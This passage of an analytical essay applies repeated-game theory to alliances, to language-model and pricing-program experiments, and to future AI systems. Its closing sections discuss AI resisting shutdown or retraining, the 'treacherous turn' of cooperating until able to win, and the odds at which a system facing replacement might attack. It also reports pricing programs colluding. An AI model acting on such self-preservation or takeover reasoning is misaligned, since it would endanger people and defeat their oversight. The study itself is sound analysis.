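| Promises kept after an attack | 18 | 8 | 26 (26%) |

Most of these alliances prevented an attack and so do not appear in the data. A historian who counted only the wars would find that allies broke three promises out of four, and might advise governments that alliances are nearly worthless. In the rose trade, by contrast, the relationships missing from the records were mainly weak ones that had ended early.

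The same reasoning could explain a fall in the observed rate over time. If firm alliances deter more attacks, so that only four of them are attacked instead of 20, allies keep about 12 promises out of 84. The rate drops from 26 to 14 percent even though no ally has become less reliable. Storm reports that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann suggest something similar. Major powers seldom appear in their data, perhaps because nuclear weapons deter attacks on them.

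This explains more of the low rate if attackers choose weak alliances much more often than firm ones. In the example, they are 16 times as likely to choose a weak one. The available evidence on deterrence suggests a smaller difference. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study of disputes between 1816 and 2000. States whose alliances required close military coordination in peacetime were 23 percent less likely to become the target of a military dispute than states whose alliances required little. If attackers struck 10 percent of the states with weak allies and 7.7 percent of those with firm ones, allies would keep about 70 percent of the promises tested, close to the true rate of 74 percent.

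That comparison probably understates the effect, because a treaty's rules on coordination are only a rough guide to whether an ally would fight, and attackers know things that no dataset records. But states may coordinate most closely with the partners they were already most willing to defend, in which case the treaty's rules are not what deters attackers. Selection almost certainly affects the rates researchers observe, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to turn a reliable set of alliances into a 14 percent success rate.

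### When weak alliances escape the test

An attack becomes a war only if the victim resists, and a state that expects no help may give in at once. Smith (1996), in *To Intervene or Not to Intervene*, found that nations with unreliable allies were more likely to surrender when attacked. He also noted that researchers can observe whether an ally keeps its word only when a war occurs. Data on wars therefore leave out some weak alliances, which can make allies look more reliable than they are.

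In the example, suppose that 76 of the 80 states with weak allies surrender and only four fight, while all 20 with firm allies fight. The researcher sees 24 wars in which allies keep about 18 promises, or 77 percent. This observed rate is slightly above the true one, even though attackers still prefer weak targets. If half of the 80 fight instead, the observed rate is 37 percent. A researcher would therefore have to know both how often states surrendered and how often enemies chose not to attack to correct the observed rate.

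When Germany demanded Czechoslovakia's border regions in 1938, Czechoslovakia had a defence treaty with France. France agreed at Munich that Germany should have the regions, and Czechoslovakia gave them up without a fight. Because there was no war, the methods described above would not count this as a broken promise, even though the French commitment failed when Czechoslovakia needed it.

Firm promises can also make war more likely, because a state that is sure of its ally may take more risks. If this led to 60 more wars among the firm alliances in the original example, allies would keep 80 promises out of 160, and the observed rate would rise from 26 to 50 percent. In July 1914 Germany assured Austria-Hungary of its support against Serbia. Austria-Hungary went to war, and Germany fought beside it. Italy, the third member of their alliance, stayed neutral, arguing that the treaty covered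 only a defensive war.

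## Experiments and arguments about AI agents

Researchers can put an AI system through the same game thousands of times and change one number at a time, which they cannot do with a government or a company. They have done this with large language models, which produce text in response to written instructions, and with simpler programs that learn by trial and error what price to charge. A separate literature uses game theory rather than tests to argue about how much more capable systems would behave.

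### Language models in repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had the OpenAI models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against one another and against simple programs. In each round, a model received the rules and the history of play as text and chose one of two options. When a program defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, just as a player using grim trigger would behave. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3.

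The game had a known length of ten rounds, so by backward induction a player that cares only about points should defect throughout. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how GPT-4 would act in a relationship with no known end.

Later studies varied the chance of another round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) set the chance that the game would end after each round at 10, 25 or 75 percent. At 75 percent, δ is only 0.25, so cooperation can survive a temptation of at most a third of one round's surplus. In that condition, Google's Gemini model defected unconditionally, which is the best choice in theory if the temptation exceeds that limit. OpenAI's model cooperated unconditionally.

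*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) used a donation game, in which a player can give up some of its payoff to give another player a larger benefit, and let language models gossip about one another's conduct. Most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.99. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But *CoopEval* (2026) found that reputation increased cooperation more when another round was less likely, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The models in that study also cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. Language models thus respond less consistently to a longer future than people did in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled experiments.

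Some apparent failures of game theory arise because the prompt omits a rule of the game. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports average cooperation of 89 to 95 percent through round 15. An earlier version of the paper described the game as lasting at most 15 rounds. Players who know that limit should defect from the start, but the researchers had not told the models about it, so cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

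To show whether the point where cooperation breaks down matters, an experiment has to test continuation probabilities (δ) both above and below it. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) calculates the lowest δ that can support cooperation in each of its games. In one, a seller earns 3 a round from good products and 4 from passing off a bad one, after which the buyer stops buying. The temptation is 1 and the surplus is 3 a round, so the seller should stay honest if δ is at least 0.25. An experiment that compared a δ of 0.5 with one of 0.9 in this game would miss the breaking point, because the seller has no reason to cheat at either value.

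### Multiplying the payoffs

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to the size of the stakes. Five commercial models each played against a copy of themselves for ten announced rounds. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each player to minimise its penalties. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. A lone defector received 0 and its partner 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, so the temptation to defect on a cooperating partner ranged from 0.02 to 2,000.

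| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

All five models changed their behaviour when every payoff was multiplied by the same number, though in different ways. This scaling should make no difference, because the temptation and the future losses change in proportion. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes, while Qwen cooperated slightly less as the numbers grew. Most of the change came at or below the original scale, and raising the penalties to 1,000 times their original size had no consistent effect.

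The experiment therefore cannot show how large a temptation cooperation can survive. To find out, researchers would have to keep the ordinary payoffs fixed and raise the temptation in a single round, as when a rival buyer suddenly offers the parts supplier $160 per part.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Each prompt contained the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish." At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues could not identify the cause.

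The models may sometimes read the penalties as rewards. The numbers would still form a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two options swapped. The choice that the researchers count as cooperation would bring a player 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0, so a selfish model that made this mistake would look cooperative. The Arabic and Chinese prompts make the mistake easier, because they list penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. Researchers can mix up the two readings too. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), which describes an earlier test on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, ranks 10 as the best payoff but labels the options as if 10 were the worst.

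### Whether points are stakes to a model

Students in laboratory experiments take their earnings home, but a language model has nothing to spend its points on, and the size of a payoff affects its choice only through how training has shaped its response to such text. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 was just as unforgiving whether the payoffs were points, dollars or coins. This could mean that its behaviour is stable, or that it had no stake in any of them.

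The results may still matter in practice. For a model that negotiates on a company's behalf, the company's money is also only numbers in a text, so the model could lose the company money if it responds oddly to small fractions. But the experiments do not show what a system would do if it had goals of its own and could advance them by breaking an agreement.

Models may also recognise the game. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles that are probably in any model's training text. Han and colleagues' prompt uses the textbook interrogation story. Akata and colleagues called the options F and J to avoid familiar names, but a model may still recognise the pattern of payoffs. It may then follow advice from its training text, such as to defect in the last round or to play tit for tat. Hiding the same payoffs in an unfamiliar business task would be a better test.

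### Pricing programs and demand spikes

Profit is closer to a real stake for a pricing program, because the program learns from it. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated competing firms that set prices using Q-learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates of the profit it will earn from then on if it charges a given price in a given situation. After each round, it moves the relevant estimate towards the profit it just earned plus δ times its highest estimate for the next round. At first it chooses prices at random, and later it usually chooses the one with the highest estimate.

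The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to collude. They also learned to punish each other. If one undercut the other, prices fell and then gradually recovered.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer extended this work to language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) and found that these models could also sustain collusion without explicit instructions. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided markets among themselves without communicating. Outside the laboratory, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose significantly as pricing software spread, though we cannot tell from margins alone whether the software had learned to punish price cuts.

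Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, tested whether learned collusion weakens when demand jumps. Two Q-learning programs sold identical goods and set their prices after observing demand, like the firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. Demand was equally likely to be low or high. A monopolist would have charged 3 when it was low and 5 when it was high. Ye ran 1,000 simulations at each of 40 discount factors. The table gives the most common pattern at two of those discount factors.

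| | δ = 0.96 | δ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of simulations with this pattern | 49% | 49% |
| Average price in slack periods | 2.66 | 2.11 |
| Average price in booms | 2.66 | 1.05 |
| Profit as a share of the most the two could earn | 81% | 40% |
| How often undercutting in a boom paid | 31% | about 55% |

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.96, collusion survived the booms. Ye forced one program to undercut the other by the smallest possible amount and followed prices until they recovered, which took seven or eight rounds on average. Undercutting was profitable in 31 percent of cases in booms and 17 percent in slack periods, but on average the program that undercut still earned 9 percent less than if it had kept its price up.

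With a discount factor δ of 0.76, the programs charged about half as much in booms as in slack periods. Rotemberg and Saloner's theory also predicts lower prices in booms, but in Ye's market it does so only when δ is below about 0.58. At 0.76, a program that undercut the monopoly price in a boom would gain 12.5 and forfeit future profits worth about 27. The programs did not keep prices high in booms even though the temptation to undercut was less than half the largest that cooperation could survive in theory.

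The low boom prices were also not a stable agreement, since undercutting was profitable more often than not. Ye traces this to the programs' short memory. They remembered only the last pair of prices, and the low price they used as a punishment was also their usual price in a boom, so they could not distinguish punishment from normal boom pricing. The results are good evidence that booms can weaken learned collusion, but not that the programs had learned the self-enforcement constraint.

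The experiments also don't show how a program would respond to an exceptionally large temptation. Ye's programs trained for more than two million rounds on average, about half of them booms, but a Q-learning table has no entry for a boom larger than any the program has encountered.

### Trade as a reason for peace

The arguments about future AI systems concern a much larger temptation. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider systems at least as capable as people, with goals that people do not share. Under present law, a company owns such a system and may switch it off or retrain it. A system that expects this has a reason to resist, which gives people who foresee the resistance a reason to act first.

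In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma that the parties play only once, because the loser does not return. A contract not to attack would not help, since there might be no court left to hear the case after a breach.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI system could then trade a new vaccine, for example, for computing time to use as it liked. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Courts can enforce individual trades of this size, but the peace itself would be a relational contract that both sides keep for the sake of future trade.

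The figure of 1,667 trades ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would simply raise the number of trades needed, which is true only for a very patient party. With a δ of 0.999 per trade, even endless trade is worth just 3,000. Trade can be worth more than the 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. That threshold corresponds to an annual discount factor of about 0.80 if the two sides trade once a day, and about 0.993 if they trade once a month.

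In the model, an attack also yields a single sum, while trade brings in income every round. In the port example, a victorious clan went on earning from what it had seized, so a more patient clan had more reason to attack. If the winner here could earn 1 a round on its own, trade would take 2,500 rounds to match the total gain from attacking, and if it could earn 3, trade would never match it.

Much therefore depends on whether an AI system would still need people after winning. Salib and Goldstein argue that it might, even if it were better than people at every task. They compare it to a lawyer who pays an accountant $300 to do her taxes because doing them herself would take half an hour, which she could bill at $500. An AI system short of computing power might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing time for its own goals. But if it were short of energy, which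 people also need to live, it would gain more by doing the work itself and taking their energy.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even very profitable trade does not guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Under their payoffs, when lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should keep the peace only if it is at least 50 percent sure that the other will. When trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only 17 percent sure.

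### Who would enforce a deal

An AI system would also have to trust people to keep their promises. A court can make a company pay the system for a vaccine, but a later government could abolish the system's right to sue. Salib and Goldstein think a bare promise not to delete an AI system would not be credible, because people give something up by keeping it and gain little. They expect people to respect contract rights for longer, because people also profit from the trade. On this view, the right to contract is self-enforcing as long as people gain more from the trade than they could by seizing the system's property.

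Power may also shift during the deal. An AI system could spend its earnings on weapons or making itself more capable, and people who expected this might attack early, as the declining state does in Fearon's model. Salib and Goldstein would therefore make the rights conditional on the system not using its wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private. These limits make the deal safer for people but leave the AI system more dependent on people's good faith.

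Cooperation is also harder to sustain when an AI model will soon be replaced. A model that a company plans to retire next month has almost no future trade to lose, and the company has little to lose by breaking its word to that model. The company could keep its promises to an old model to earn the trust of new ones, as in Bull's account of employment. But workers can tell one another how their employer treated them, whereas an AI company may control much of what its next model learns about the last.

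### Cooperating until it can win

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI system with hostile goals may cooperate while it is weak, because people would shut it down or change it if it misbehaved, and then attack once it is strong enough to win. He called this a treacherous turn. Like the enemy in Sobel's model, the system behaves well in order to betray later, but its opportunity can come from its own growing strength.

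Using Salib and Goldstein's numbers, suppose future trade is worth 3,000 to an AI system, a successful attack is worth 5,000 and a failed attack is worth nothing. The system attacks once its chance of success exceeds 60 percent, but it may behave the same way at 10 percent as at 59 percent. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to restrain any system unless it could win with few losses and almost no risk, but that holds only while trade is worth nearly as much as victory.

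One reply is that training may produce habits that do not depend on calculated gain. A system that keeps its promises out of habit would not look for chances to gain by breaking them. The OpenAI model that cooperated unconditionally when the game was likely to end behaved as if it had such a habit. The five models in Han and colleagues' study were not patient strategists either, since their choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's, and Qwen cooperated less after its partner had cooperated.

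This evidence only weakly supports relying on habit. The same models changed their behaviour with the size of the numbers and the language of the prompt, so a habit that ignores gain may still fail for some other reason. The reasoning models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also responded more strongly to the discount factor than other models, which suggests systems may calculate more as they become better at reasoning. Developers also cannot easily train or test a system on a real chance to seize power.

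Another reply is that the system may never get a single decisive opportunity, or could not be sure of recognising one. People might retaliate or destroy the resources it wanted, and other AI systems might side with them. Uncertainty deters an attack only if it lowers the expected gain or the system dislikes risk. A system that thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 50 or 90 percent will treat it as 70 percent, which is enough in the example.

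A system that expects people to replace it after ten more trades has only 30 to lose, so a chance of success above 0.6 percent would be enough to tempt it to attack. An attack at those odds would almost certainly fail, and people would learn from it. A system with a secure future has more to lose and would wait for much better odds, but it also has time to become stronger.
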